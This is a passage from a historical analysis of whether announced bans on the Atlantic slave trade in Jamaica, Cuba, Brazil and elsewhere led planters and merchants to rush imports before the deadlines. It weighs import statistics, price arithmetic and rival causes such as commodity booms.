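Fox told the Commons that British ships took 30,000 to 40,000 people a year from Africa. If almost half went to foreign colonies, British colonies were importing perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 a year, or slightly more, when the Commons voted. From 1795 to 1808 British ships carried about 366,000 people to the British Caribbean, or more than 26,000 a year. Some of this increase was due to imports into colonies Britain captured during the war, such as Trinidad and Demerara.

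Jamaica, the largest British market, is a better test. Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* gives totals from official records of imports and exports. The averages below come from those totals, which leave out smuggling.

| Years | Landed per year | Kept on the island per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1771–1780 | 8,300 | 7,100 |
| 1781–1790 (no figure for 1788) | 9,400 | 7,000 |
| 1791–1800 | 14,400 | 12,200 |
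| 1801–March 1808 | 9,300 | 8,200 |

The highest annual imports of the 1790s were 23,018, in 1793. In the other nine years of the decade, imports ranged from 7,970 to 19,300 and averaged about 13,400.

The 1793 peak in imports fits a rush in which the Commons vote frightened merchants and planters into acting at once. If planters had been hurrying to beat the ban due on 1 January 1796, imports should have peaked in 1794 or 1795. A slaving voyage took many months, so ships that merchants fitted out after April 1792 would have landed many of their captives in 1793. By then the Lords had stalled and Britain was at war with France, which made the ban look much less likely.

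The change in the ban's prospects would have greatly affected a planter's decision about when to buy enslaved people. In mid-1792 the proposed date was three and a half years away. With interest at 8 percent and births offsetting deaths, a planter who was certain of the ban had reason to buy at once if he expected it to raise prices by more than 31 percent. If he thought the ban had only a one-in-four chance, and that prices would otherwise stay the same, he needed to expect it to raise them by about 124 percent.

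But the boom that followed the revolt in Saint-Domingue explains the high imports at least as well. Saint-Domingue had also been a major coffee producer, and the price of coffee in London more than doubled within five years. The price of sugar rose by about 20 percent. Sheridan attributes Jamaica's heavy imports to these prices rather than to the threat of abolition. Imports also stayed fairly high on average across the decade, although the proposed ban had lapsed by 1796.

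The price of captives in Jamaica averaged £45 in 1792 to 1795 and £58 in the following four years, a rise of 29 percent. The rise happened without a ban, so it shows strong demand from planters. But four years' interest at 8 percent would have cost a buyer 36 percent. A planter who bought in 1793 only because he expected higher prices would probably have lost money, even if everyone he bought survived.

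The owners of Worthy Park, a large Jamaican sugar estate, bought 144 people in 1792 and 81 in 1793. Almost a quarter of the new arrivals died within three years. The estate recorded 74 deaths between 1783 and 1791 and 137 between 1792 and 1796. The purchases began in the year of the Commons vote, but the owners may have been expanding because of the boom, as others were.

A smaller share of captives died at sea in the 1790s than in most of the trade's history. A study of 301 British voyages between 1791 and 1797 found that 5.65 percent of captives died on average. At that rate, about 1,400 people would have died on the ships that landed 23,018 in Jamaica in 1793. John Riland, who travelled to Jamaica on a slave ship in 1801, saw an officer shake his whip at captives who would not eat. They put a little rice in their mouths and threw it into the sea when he turned away. Twelve of the 240 or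 so people on board died in seven weeks.

The extra years did not produce the balanced population that the gradualists had promised. In a sample of nearly 50,000 people who reached Jamaica between 1791 and 1798, only 38 percent were women or girls. Between 1801 and the end of the trade, deaths in Jamaica exceeded births by 41,772, so about 70 percent of the captives kept there replaced people who had died. The enslaved population shrank after imports stopped. Parliament never enacted a firm end date or Dundas's rules on women, so this is not quite a fair test of his plan, but it does suggest that more time alone would not have led planters to solve the problem.

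### Restrictions before the final ban

Britain restricted the slave trade in stages before abolishing it. In October 1805 Pitt's ministers issued an Order in Council, a rule that did not need a vote in Parliament, to limit the import of captives into newly conquered colonies. Parliament confirmed the limits in the next two years, according to Drescher's *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*.

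A rush could have been largest in these colonies. George Canning had told the Commons in 1802 that Trinidad had almost as much unused land fit for sugar as Jamaica. Traders had taken nearly 700,000 Africans to Jamaica over a century to build up an enslaved population of 250,000. Trinidad had only about 10,000 enslaved people, and Wilberforce feared that developing it would require a million more. Planters on the older islands had less reason to hurry. According to Morgan, a Barbadian attorney said in 1801 that he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans.

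In 1806 Parliament also banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign countries, as Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* describes. The law should have kept British captains out of Charleston too, which makes them a less likely cause of its final surge, although some may have ignored the law or sailed before it took effect.

In July 1806, Parliament restricted which ships could enter the slave trade. Both Houses had just promised to abolish the trade, and the bill's supporters feared that merchants would rush extra ships into it before the ban. For two years, owners could not send a ship to Africa for captives unless it had already worked in the trade or they had already contracted to use it there. Dundas had proposed nearly the same rule in 1792. British law already limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size, so restricting the fleet also limited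 how many people merchants could legally transport.

Under the restriction, owners could still send existing slave ships out more often, or use ships that had made only occasional slaving voyages. The restriction also protected established merchants from new competitors during the last profitable months. But it stayed in force throughout the final Act's notice period, so no one could respond to the announcement of abolition by buying an ordinary merchant ship and sending it to Africa for slaves.

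The earlier restrictions also made it easier to pass a ban with little warning. According to Hansard, a supporter of the bill told the Commons on 23 February 1807 that the African trade had used only about one twenty-fourth of the capital in Britain's export trade during the ten years before 1800. He argued that later laws must have reduced the share further, leaving only a remnant of the trade to abolish.

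### The dates of the 1807 Act

The Act became law on 25 March 1807 and set two deadlines. Ships had to clear a British port by 1 May, and captains had to land their captives by 1 March 1808. Merchants therefore had only five weeks to prepare additional voyages. Ships that left in time then had about ten months to reach Africa, buy captives and cross the Atlantic.

A single landing deadline in March 1808 would have left much more room for a rush. Merchants could have kept sending ships throughout the spring and summer of 1807 if they expected them to reach the colonies in time. With only a sailing deadline, captains could have waited on the African coast for as long as it took to fill their ships. The two dates together limited the number and length of the final voyages. Under this concession to merchants with ships at sea, captains continued to buy people and carry them into slavery during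 the ten months between the deadlines.

Owners hurried to get their ships cleared. The *Kitty's Amelia* did not leave Liverpool until 27 July 1807, but her voyage was legal because customs officers had cleared her before 1 May. This was a form of grandfathering, since an owner could secure the right to a voyage before the ship was ready to sail.

Her captain, Hugh Crow, reached Kingston in January 1808. He later recalled finding more than a dozen slave ships in the harbour, some there for months with most of their captives unsold. People were dying on board while the captains waited for buyers. Crow's account suggests that merchants had brought more captives than planters wanted at the asking price, as they did at Charleston in the same months. Planters could apparently have bought more people and chose not to, so the account does not show a rush by planters.

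Jamaica's imports also show little sign of a large final surge. They averaged about a third less per year from 1801 to March 1808 than in the 1790s. That average could still include a late rise. If imports had doubled from the start of 1807, for example, the same total would mean about 8,000 people a year before then and 16,000 a year afterwards, still well below the level of 1793.

Charleston's imports rose by about 70 percent in 1807 alone. South Carolina had no limit on new ships, and merchants could land captives until the last day of the year. The contrast with Britain is consistent with the British restrictions having worked. But Carolina's cotton planters were also expanding quickly, while the British government had closed off much of its own new land, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the ship restriction and short notice and how much from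 weaker British demand.

### France's five-year clause

The British government faced a much longer notice period in 1814. It had captured Martinique and Guadeloupe during the war, and British law then barred slave ships from both islands. The Treaty of Paris of 30 May 1814 returned them to France. In an additional article, France promised to end its slave trade within five years and to support general abolition at the coming peace congress. Until the French trade ended, French merchants could still import captives, but only into French colonies.

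Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, wanted an immediate end to the French slave trade. French ministers replied that British planters had been able to stock their estates during the long debate over abolition, and that French planters needed time to do the same. Dundas had wanted the same kind of delay for British planters in 1792.

British abolitionists feared that French merchants would use the five years to bring more captives to the returned islands. They also feared that France would try to reconquer Saint-Domingue, now independent Haiti, and rebuild its plantations with hundreds of thousands of new captives. With interest at 8 percent and births offsetting deaths, buying five years ahead paid only if prices would rise by about 47 percent or more. But planters on Martinique and Guadeloupe had gone several years without legal imports and might have bought heavily as soon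 as the trade reopened, even without considering the deadline.

In the summer of 1814 Parliament received about 800 petitions against the clause, with some 750,000 signatures, compared with the 508 petitions abolitionists had collected before the vote of April 1792. The British government reopened the question with France and offered money or a West Indian island in return for immediate abolition. France refused, but agreed in November to keep its slave ships away from much of the West African coast north of the equator.

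Napoleon returned to power in March 1815 and banned the French slave trade on 29 March, probably in part to win British goodwill. His decree ended the five-year period after ten months, before French merchants could make much use of it. After his defeat at Waterloo, the restored royal government gave in to British pressure and kept the ban, but French traders continued to smuggle captives through the 1820s.

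## Treaty deadlines in Cuba before 1820 and Brazil before 1830

By 1815 Denmark, Britain, the United States and France had banned the slave trade, at least on paper. British ministers then pressed the remaining slave-trading countries to do the same by treaty. Spain agreed in 1817 and Brazil in 1826, and each treaty gave traders about three years' notice. Traders went on landing captives illegally for decades after both deadlines, so it is less obvious than in the earlier cases why anyone would have hurried to buy beforehand.

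### The treaty with Spain

In April 1814 William Wilberforce wrote that Spain and Portugal "may surely be compelled into assent", according to Murray's chapter *The treaty of 1817* (1981). That July the Spanish king agreed with Britain that the slave trade was unjust, but he promised only to consider how to end it.

Britain and Spain signed a treaty on 23 September 1817. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*, Spanish subjects had to stop buying captives north of the equator once the governments exchanged ratifications, which happened that November. South of the equator, they could keep buying captives until 30 May 1820.

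Captains who had lawfully left a Spanish port before the first date got six extra months to finish their voyages, and those who left before the second got five, until 30 October 1820. Alonso Sansón (2024), in *El comercio y los buques negreros en el puerto de La Habana*, puts a round trip from Havana to Africa at four to twelve months, so a ship that left in the last week of May needed an unusually fast voyage to stay within the law. At least two owners took that risk. The crews of the schooners *Catalina* and *Bella Dolores* signed their contracts on 20 May 1820 and sailed a week later, three days before the departure deadline.

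Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 on 20 February 1818, more than two years before the full ban began. The money was to cover Spanish slave ships that the British had seized and any losses from the ban. Because Britain had to pay so early, it could not withhold the money if Spain then failed to enforce the ban. The payment also gave Cuban slave traders no reason to cooperate. None of it reached them, according to Felipe González's *Foundation and Growth of the Cuban-Based Transatlantic Slave Trade, 1790-1820* (2019).

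Enforcement depended on British and Spanish warships and on two courts with judges from both countries. A warship could detain a slave ship only if it found captives on board, so an owner did not risk detention on the outward voyage. It also could not detain a ship for carrying more people than its passport allowed. The passport limit was five captives for every two tons, while instructions to Havana captains from 1811 to 1815 had assumed three for every two tons. On that basis, a 200-ton ship could now legally carry 500 people instead of 300, although Alonso Sansón also mentions an older rule of two or three per ton.

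### Arrivals in Havana

Most captives brought to Cuba landed at Havana. The table gives the SlaveVoyages figures for the port and Alonso Sansón's count from Cuban archives and newspapers.

| Year | SlaveVoyages | Alonso Sansón's count | Ships in his count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1814 | 4,908 | 3,859 | 30 |
| 1815 | 8,873 | 9,723 | 45 |
| 1816 | 20,967 | 18,871 | 81 |
| 1817 | 31,972 | 28,311 | 111 |
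| 1818 | 20,394 | 21,149 | 75 |
| 1819 | 18,080 | 16,369 | 69 |
| 1820 | 20,100 | 17,716 | 74 |

The two counts differ by up to a quarter in a single year, but both peak in 1817 at six or seven times the 1814 level. Traders sent more ships, and each ship landed about twice as many people on average. An older series by the historian Herbert Klein shows only 1,356 arrivals in 1819 and 536 in 1820, but it relies on customs returns with many months missing. The apparent collapse before the deadline is almost certainly an artefact of those gaps.

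Felipe González, who also counted arrivals at Cuba's smaller ports, finds that about 4,800 people landed on the whole island in 1814 and 35,000 in 1817. From 1815 to 1820, traders landed 149,200, more than in all the centuries before 1790. At the average death rate in SlaveVoyages, about 20,500 others died on the way.

Some voyages were far deadlier than average. In 1817 the frigate *Herculina* took 558 people on board at Zanzibar, in East Africa. During a storm on the way to Puerto Rico, 40 men and boys and 25 women and girls drowned between the decks. When the ship reached Havana in February 1818, only 290 captives were left. In another case, brought before a Havana court in 1818, the captain of the *Mariquita* had 120 captives thrown into the sea because he feared losing the whole expedition.

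### What merchants and officials expected

Slaveholders in Havana had worried about a ban since 1811, when a deputy in the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, proposed ending the trade. Some people in Cuba threatened independence and union with the United States if the proposal passed. It failed, but the peace negotiations of 1814 and 1815 raised the prospect of a ban again. In November 1815 Francisco de Arango y Parreño, who had long argued the Cuban planters' case and now sat on the royal council for the colonies, warned colleagues in Havana that "the slave trade is about to fall".

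Felipe González concludes that merchants knew the legal trade would soon end and fitted out as many voyages as they could, which made 1817 the peak year. Alonso Sansón more cautiously suggests that rumours of the coming treaty explain the peak. The treaty itself came too late to be the cause. Sailing to Africa and back took months, so most of the ships that arrived in 1817 must have left before the signing.

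A royal licence of 1804 allowed Spanish subjects to import captives for twelve years and was due to expire in April 1816. The Spanish government extended it provisionally that summer and renewed it on the original terms in February 1817. Merchants who trusted the renewal had no reason to hurry, but those who had heard that the British were pressing the king for a ban had good reason to import captives quickly.

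Officials also helped merchants import more slaves. In March 1817 the government let slave ships sail directly to Africa from Matanzas, a port near the new sugar estates, and in September it allowed imports of foreign gunpowder for the African trade. After the treaty, the crown issued an order on 14 January 1818 telling merchants to use the time that remained. Danish ministers had likewise encouraged more slave trading after agreeing to end it.

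Madrid also tried to copy another part of the Danish plan. In January 1817 it recommended importing more women and promoting marriages among enslaved people. The colonial government agreed that a third of each ship's captives should be female, but nobody enforced this. Planters had resisted such rules for years because, as Arango wrote in 1811, a pregnant woman worked less and needed better food, so raising a child on the estate cost more than buying one of the same age at market. Planters who reasoned this way depended on the slave trade for their future workers.

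### Did the deadline bring imports forward?

Imports at Havana fell by a quarter in 1818 and by almost another quarter in 1819, whereas in Charleston they had climbed every year until the last. If Cuban planters had been buying ahead of the May 1820 ban, imports should have risen as the date approached, because the price increase needed to justify buying early was shrinking. With interest at 8 percent and births offsetting deaths, the price after the ban had to be at least 23 percent higher to justify buying in September 1817, but only about 3 percent higher by the end of 1819.

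Some evidence suggests a late rush. Imports rose slightly in 1820, although traders could land captives legally only until the end of October. If nearly all of that year's captives arrived in those ten months, about 1,770 people landed each month, compared with 1,360 a month in 1819. Felipe González also finds an increase in arrivals on French ships just before the ban. French captains brought almost 6,000 people to Cuba from 1815 to 1820 and landed nearly half of them outside Havana, so Havana's figures may miss part of a final rush. But the records for both 1819 and 1820 have gaps, and a few missing months could account for the small difference between the two years.

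The ban on buying north of the equator may have hidden a stronger response. Many Cuban traders had built their business on buying captives at the Rio Pongo, in present-day Guinea. From late 1817 they could lawfully buy only further south, where voyages usually took longer and needed larger ships. Imports could therefore have fallen in 1818 even if planters wanted more captives than before. It is unclear how many merchants obeyed the rule, since a captain could buy captives at the Rio Pongo and claim to have come from Angola.

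Peace explains the overall rise in imports at least as well as the deadline does. Cuban imports had always depended heavily on whether Spain was at war. When Spain made peace with Britain in 1802, arrivals at Havana jumped from 2,216 to 14,982 in a single year, although no treaty against the trade was expected. They then fell to 10,549 in 1803 and 9,336 in 1804, although the peace lasted almost to the end of 1804. Planters had presumably caught up on purchases delayed by the war. The decline after 1817 looks much the same.

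Imports peaked in the first year of the earlier peace but only in the third calendar year of the later one. Merchants' expectations of a ban could explain the delay, but so could a shortage of ships. In 1802 British and American traders already had fleets at work and sent them to Havana. By 1815 both countries had banned the trade, and Cuban merchants were still building a fleet. Alonso Sansón found 220 contracts for the sale of ships, mostly American, between 1808 and 1820.

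Cuban merchants also had to learn how to run the slave trade. In 1809 Santiago de la Cuesta y Manzanal, one of the largest slave traders in Havana, sent young Spaniards to Africa on his ships to learn how to buy captives, what goods to offer and when to sail. American slave traders who moved to Havana after their own country's ban brought more expertise. The American and British bans had pushed part of the trade to Cuba, and Cuban merchants would have needed some years to expand enough to meet the demand.

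Demand for slaves was also growing, because Cuban planters had been clearing land for sugar and coffee since the collapse of Saint-Domingue. Slave imports at Havana averaged about 18,700 a year from 1815 to 1820 by Alonso Sansón's count, 61 percent more than in 1802 to 1804. A decade of plantation growth could account for most of that increase.

The estimate of excess imports depends almost entirely on the baseline. If traders would have kept landing people at the 1816 rate without a ban, they landed about 8,000 more than expected at Havana from 1817 to 1820. This could be too low, because some merchants were already anticipating a ban in 1816. If imports would have returned to the 1802 to 1804 average, the excess from 1815 to 1820 was about 42,000, but that figure wrongly attributes to the deadline all the imports caused by growth in sugar and coffee. The lower figure seems closer to the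 truth, and nearly all of it comes from the jump in 1817, before the treaty could have had any effect. So the case for a rush in Cuba depends mainly on what merchants had heard before the announcement.

### Brazil's convention of 1826

Brazil was a much larger market. Even in Cuba's peak year of 1817, when the island received 35,000 captives, 48,000 arrived in Brazil. Brazil declared independence from Portugal in 1822 and needed British recognition, which Britain would grant only in return for a ban on the slave trade. The two governments signed a convention on 23 November 1826 and exchanged ratifications on 13 March 1827. The trade would become illegal and count as piracy three years after that exchange, in March 1830.

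Bethell's *Brazil and the slave trade, 1827–1839* (2010) quotes Robert Gordon, the British minister in Rio de Janeiro, who warned London within days that the treaty would be "in the highest degree unpopular". Gordon later admitted that Brazil had given way at Britain's request, against the wishes of the whole country.

Arrivals rose in the last years of the legal trade and fell sharply once it ended. Most of the captives went to Rio de Janeiro and the surrounding provinces. *Widespread social commitment to slavery and inequality* uses Rio police records of newly arrived Africans, mainly from between 1825 and 1830. The records cover 114,854 people sold in the south and south-east of Brazil. If all of these sales fell within those six years, they averaged about 19,000 a year. This average indicates the size of the market but not how sales changed from year to year, and the police may have registered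 only some of the people who landed.

Brazilian buyers faced a calculation similar to the Cuban one. With interest at 8 percent, a planter who bought in March 1827 needed the price to rise 26 percent by 1830 to break even if births offset deaths, or 47 percent if 5 percent of the people he bought died each year. A planter who bought in March 1829 needed a rise of only 8 or 14 percent. Buying ahead should therefore produce a rise in imports in 1828 and 1829, which fits the deadline better than Cuba's early peak does.

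But coffee was expanding quickly in the hills inland from Rio in the same years. Planters clearing forest for new estates needed workers immediately and would have bought many captives even without a ban. Peace could also have raised imports in 1829, as it had in Cuba in 1802, because Brazil had fought Buenos Aires until 1828 and privateers had attacked Brazilian shipping during the war.

The fall in imports after March 1830 is more useful evidence than the falls in the earlier cases, because Brazilian officials did little to stop the trade in the long run. If coffee alone had driven the earlier rise, smugglers should have found eager buyers straight away. The temporary fall and later recovery suggest that many planters already had the workers they wanted and did not need to buy again for a few years. But traders may also have been waiting to see how seriously the government took the convention,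 especially after Brazil passed its own law against the trade in November 1831.

Planters may also have prepared by counting on births among the people they enslaved. *An elastic demographic logic* examines how large slaveholders in Rio de Janeiro responded to British pressure, especially in the 1810s and 1820s. It disputes a common view among Brazilian historians that planters relied on the slave trade for all the workers they needed, and that an enslaved population in Brazil could not grow through births. If some planters expected more births, they had less reason to buy in a hurry. But, as on St. Croix, children born during the notice period were too young to replace adult workers when it ended.

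### Why hurry before a ban that failed?

The trade continued illegally on a large scale after both bans. Felipe González's totals imply that about 540,000 people landed in Cuba after 1820, or nearly 12,000 a year until the trade ended in the 1860s. This was less than half the rate of 1815 to 1820 but more than in any year from 1811 to 1815. In Brazil the ban reduced imports even less over the long run. Traders landed at least three-quarters of a million people there in the 1830s and 1840s, or at least 37,500 a year, compared with roughly 42,000 a year over the previous three decades. Planters who waited could usually have bought captives later.

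Cuban planters and merchants expected an economic catastrophe if Spain fully carried out the treaty, according to Murray's *Odious Commerce* (1981). Opponents resisted even the publication of the royal decree, arguing that it might set off unrest among enslaved people. The captain-general, who governed the island, had to compromise, so he published the decree only in the Havana newspapers and informed the rest of the island through the lieutenant-governors. The planters' fear of ruin seems to have been sincere, but they also had good reason to exaggerate it when asking Madrid for more time.

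Buying early could make sense even for a planter who doubted that the government would enforce the ban. Suppose he saw only a one-in-five chance of enforcement, and expected prices to rise by half if it happened and otherwise stay the same. At 8 percent interest, with births offsetting deaths, it still made sense to buy up to fifteen months early, compared with more than five years if he were certain of enforcement. Doubt should therefore make a rush shorter and later without preventing it. This fits a late rise in Brazil but fits Cuba badly, since arrivals there peaked almost three years before the deadline.

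Merchants had a stronger reason to hurry than planters did. Even a merchant who expected to keep trading illegally knew that each voyage would become riskier. Under a Spanish order of December 1817, anyone who broke the ban faced confiscation of his property and ten years' imprisonment in the Philippines. Until the deadline, a merchant could legally load captives south of the equator, insure his ship and sell the captives openly in Havana. It made sense to complete as many voyages as possible before then, even if he was sure of finding buyers afterwards. Felipe González describes merchants sending out extra ships while they prepared to continue after the ban.

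Havana merchants had also seen that traders could evade a ban but risked having their ships captured by the British. After 1808, Americans who wanted to stay in the trade had often sold their ships to Spaniards on paper. The owners of the brig *Albert*, from Charleston, for example, transferred it to a Spanish subject in the Canary Islands and then sailed on it as his agents. The British captured it in March 1810 with 129 captives on board. The historian David Eltis found that of about fifty Cuba-bound slave ships that the British navy captured between 1808 and 1817, all but two had come from British or American ports or had false Spanish papers. Havana merchants had helped foreigners evade their bans for years and could expect to find similar ways around their own.

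Governments enforced the bans weakly, but this became clear only later. Moreno García (2003) shows in *La cuestión de la trata en el Trienio Liberal (1820-1823)* that a majority of Cuban and Spanish deputies in Spain opposed measures against the illegal trade between 1820 and 1823. A planter deciding whether to buy in 1819 could not have counted on those votes. In Brazil the outcome was uncertain for longer. Mesquita argues in *O Comércio Atlântico de Escravos em Disputa (1826-1831)* that foreign pressure led the country's ruling class to organise to protect its interests and fend off British coercion. The slaveholders were working to make the ban fail, but in 1829 they could not yet be sure of succeeding.

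The merchants' reasons are better documented than the planters'. Letters, royal orders and shipping records show that Cuban traders expected a ban and sent out more ships. They do not show whether planters bought the additional captives because they feared a shortage or because they had new sugar land to work. The deadline could have raised imports by hurrying merchants, even if no planter was buying ahead. The merchants would then have had to sell the additional people at lower prices or hold them until prices recovered, as merchants did at Charleston.

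## What the historical cases share, and how much the deadlines caused

Imports rose before some of the deadlines but not before others, and longer notice did not produce larger surges. The import figures in the table are yearly averages of people landed, except for St. Croix, where they are rough estimates of net imports.

| Deadline | Notice | Certainty of the date | Yearly imports before and during notice | State help or hindrance | Main rival cause |
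|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Croix, Danish edict | nearly 11 years | Firm, though planters hoped for an extension | 500, then just over 1,000 | Loans, an open trade, rewards for importing women | Sugar boom |
| US mainland, 1788–1803 | 20 years | Earliest date for a possible ban | 2,400, then 1,300 | State bans | No surge to explain |
| South Carolina, 1804–1807 | 4 years | Probable, then certain from March 1807 | 900, then 16,700 (all mainland ports) | State reopened the trade | Cotton and held-back demand |
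| Jamaica, Commons vote of 1792 | under 4 years | Never became law | 9,400, then 14,400 (whole 1790s) | Little of either | Sugar and coffee boom |
| Jamaica, Act of 1807 | 11 months | Firm | 9,300 across 1801–1808 | Limits on ships | No clear surge |
| Havana, treaty of 1817 | 2 years 8 months | Firm on paper, doubtful in practice | 19,000, then 18,400 | Crown urged merchants to use the time | Peace and new plantations |
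| Brazil, convention of 1826 | about 3 years | Firm on paper, doubtful in practice | 43,000 in 1825, then higher | Navy guarded slave ships | Coffee |

Strictly speaking, Havana had no surge during its notice period. By Alonso Sansón's count, slightly more people landed per year from 1815 to 1817 than from 1818 to 1820. Landings had risen steeply before the treaty, from an average of 6,300 a year between 1811 and 1814.

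### Timing, comparison and price

South Carolina fits the expected timing best. Imports there rose every year and were highest in the last three months. Brazil's late rise also fits. But Jamaica's imports peaked in 1793, just as the ban was becoming less likely, and Havana's peaked almost three years before its deadline. The population counts for St. Croix are too many years apart to show when its surge came.

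Jamaica can be compared with St. Croix because planters on both islands sold sugar in the same boom, but only those on St. Croix had a deadline fixed by law. Jamaica's annual net imports of captives rose by 74 percent between the 1780s and the 1790s, while St. Croix's roughly doubled. If St. Croix had only matched Jamaica's growth, its net imports would have been almost 900 people a year instead of just over 1,000. The boom would then explain nearly three-quarters of the increase, and the deadline and the state loans together would explain the rest. This estimate could understate the ban's effect, because fear of abolition may also have encouraged buying in Jamaica, and St. Croix had little good land left for planters to expand onto during a boom.

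South Carolina can be compared with Havana. Arrivals of captives in Havana fell from 9,336 in 1804 to 4,700 in 1807, while arrivals in Charleston roughly tripled. A general boom in demand would have raised both. But Spain went to war with Britain at the end of 1804, and traders who avoided Havana may have gone to Charleston instead. Alonso Sansón ranks Charleston first among the places that sent captives to Cuba before 1810, St. Thomas second and St. Croix fourth, so some of the captives counted as imports to Charleston and the Danish islands did not stay there.

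Brazil is harder to compare with another market because its trade had been growing for decades. Florentino (2009), in *Tráfico atlântico, mercado colonial e famílias escravas*, estimates that about 10,000 enslaved people a year arrived at Rio de Janeiro in the late eighteenth century. The enslaved population of the surrounding captaincy almost doubled between 1789 and 1824, before the convention. Wartime naval protection weakens the argument that peace with Buenos Aires in 1828 caused the late rise. Oliveira (2023) describes how the Brazilian navy stationed ships north of Luanda, in present-day Angola, to protect slave traders from Argentine privateers.

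Prices are the weakest evidence for a rush. They did not jump on St. Croix after the ban, and merchants in Charleston waited months to sell the people they had held back. Brazil may be an exception. Lambais and Palma (2025), in *African Slavery and the Reckoning of Brazil*, find that the price of enslaved men rose sharply after successive bans and tighter enforcement. But they date the second ban to Brazil's own 1831 law, more than a year after the treaty deadline, so the increase is weak evidence about the deadline.

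Only South Carolina provides strong evidence of a deadline effect. Its imports peaked at the end, and merchants in Africa and Charleston acted as though they were running out of time. The reference article *Slave Trade, African* attributes the surge to both pent-up demand and the coming federal ban. Pent-up demand explains the first two years well, but the ban better explains the last two.

The evidence that the deadlines caused the surges is partial for St. Croix and Brazil. The Danish decision to end the trade certainly raised imports, because it led to the loans and subsidies, but it is unclear how many planters hurried because of the date. In Brazil, the timing is consistent with a rush before the ban, and imports recovered after a temporary fall, but coffee planters were also buying heavily.

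The evidence that a deadline caused a surge is weak for Jamaica after the Commons vote and for Cuba after the treaty, because the timing is wrong. The Cuban evidence would be partial rather than weak if the notice period began in 1814 or 1815, when merchants first had good reason to expect a ban. The long American delay before 1803 shows no rush, but the state bans make it a poor test of what planters would have done with open ports.

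### Estimates of excess imports

No published study seems to use a formal model to estimate excess imports before any of these bans. The closest work, by Lambais and Palma, measures what happened to wages afterwards. They studied free unskilled workers in Salvador and Rio de Janeiro, who competed with enslaved workers for many jobs. They compared these workers' wages with a combination of wages elsewhere, weighted to move in parallel with them before each ban. They estimate that the bans of 1808 raised wages in Brazil by 28 percent, and that those of 1831 and 1850 each raised them by around 40 percent.

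Lambais and Palma infer from the immediate fall in arrivals after each ban that people had not anticipated the bans. This inference is weak, because arrivals would also have fallen immediately, and probably further, if traders had rushed to beat a deadline. Brazilian buyers had also known the treaty's date for three years, so even if they doubted that the government would enforce the ban, it did not take them by surprise.

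The model does include a motive for buying ahead. It treats the yearly cost of holding an enslaved person as the sale price multiplied by

r + δ − π + m

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate of loss from deaths and escapes, π is the expected rise in price and m covers other risks. With a price of 100, interest at 8 percent, losses at 5 percent and no other risks, holding one person for a year costs the owner 13. If he expects the price to rise by 10 percent that year, the cost falls to 3. A coming ban can therefore make it much cheaper to own someone now, even before the price has changed. Lambais and Palma do not use this to estimate how many people planters bought early.

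Their wage method could be adapted to do so, with arrivals in place of wages and the announcement in place of the ban. It would be difficult to find comparison ports that the ban did not affect, since the same merchants often supplied several markets.

Martins (2025), in *Capital and Coercion*, used tax censuses to study how slaveholders in two districts of the Cape Colony, in present-day South Africa, adjusted after Britain's 1807 ban. He tested five theories and found most support for the one that households treated enslaved people as capital assets. This fits the idea that buyers thought about future prices, but he did not measure purchases made ahead of the ban.

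Without a formal estimate, the best available figures are ranges based on simple guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

| Case | Low estimate | High estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Croix, 1792–1804 | 1,800 | 6,300 | Low: imports would have grown as fast as Jamaica's. High: they would have stayed at their earlier level. |
| South Carolina, 1806–1807 | 12,000 | 20,000 | Low: the rise in 1806 had other causes, and imports would then have levelled off. High: imports would have grown by 12 percent a year from 1805. |
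| Jamaica, 1793 | 0 | 9,600 | Low: the boom explains the peak. High: imports would have matched the average for the rest of the decade. |
| Havana, 1817–1820 | 0 | 8,000 | Low: peace and new plantations explain the peak. High: imports would have stayed at the 1816 level. |

The uncertainty is wider than these ranges. If South Carolina would have kept its own ban without the federal date, which seems unlikely, its excess would be close to 67,000. For Brazil, even a small percentage error matters, because if the deadline raised landings by only 10 percent above the 1825 level for three years, about 13,000 additional people arrived, more than the low estimate for South Carolina.

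Planters could also prepare for a ban by buying younger people rather than more people. Florentino, in *British abolitionism and trade in enslaved children to Brazil, 1810-1850*, argues that Brazilian slaveholders under British pressure used the trade in children to make slavery last longer. A ten-year-old who survived could work decades longer than someone bought at forty. Florentino tests the idea against slave ship records and the inventories of large rural estates near Rio. If he is right, total imports understate how much planters prepared for the end of the trade.

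### What a delay costs

People often mix up two comparisons when they judge a delayed ban. A delayed ban eventually leads to fewer arrivals than no ban would, if it holds for long enough. But when it is compared with an immediate ban, every legal arrival during the notice period counts as a result of the delay, including arrivals that would have been normal in earlier years.

Suppose a colony normally imports 1,000 people a year. The government announces a ban with ten years' notice, and imports rise to 1,500 a year, so 15,000 people arrive before the ban starts. At the normal rate, that would have taken fifteen years, so the ban must hold for more than five years before total arrivals are lower than they would have been without it. An immediate ban that held would have prevented all 15,000 arrivals.

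More generally, if normal imports are m a year and imports during N years of notice are s, the ban must hold for

N(s − m) / m

years to offset the excess. Smuggling lengthens this period. If traders in the example illegally land 600 people a year after the ban, it prevents only 400 arrivals a year and needs twelve and a half years to offset the excess.

The actual bans varied widely in how long they took to offset the surge. The high estimate for South Carolina assumes that legal imports would have reached about 13,700 people in 1807. If legal imports would have stayed at that level without the federal ban, and smugglers brought in about 1,000 people a year after it, the ban offset an excess of 20,000 in about nineteen months. On St. Croix, the low estimate implies about two years and the high estimate more than twelve. In Brazil, the illegal trade was so large that the ban prevented at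 most about 4,500 landings a year over the following two decades. At that rate, it would have taken almost three years to offset even a 10 percent surge.

The people traders captured during the notice period were not the same people the ban later spared, so this arithmetic does not mean that a ban repairs the harm done by a surge. At the average death rate in SlaveVoyages, traders who landed 15,000 people had forced about 17,100 onto ships, about 2,100 of whom died. SlaveVoyages separately lists 277 voyages on which the ship sank after leaving Africa and the captives died. Arrival figures exclude all of these deaths.

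The harm also continued into later generations, because children inherited their mothers' enslavement. In the United States, births increased the enslaved population by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the 20,000 people in the high estimate for South Carolina and their descendants would have numbered about 54,000 after fifty years.

### Could governments have banned the trade at once?

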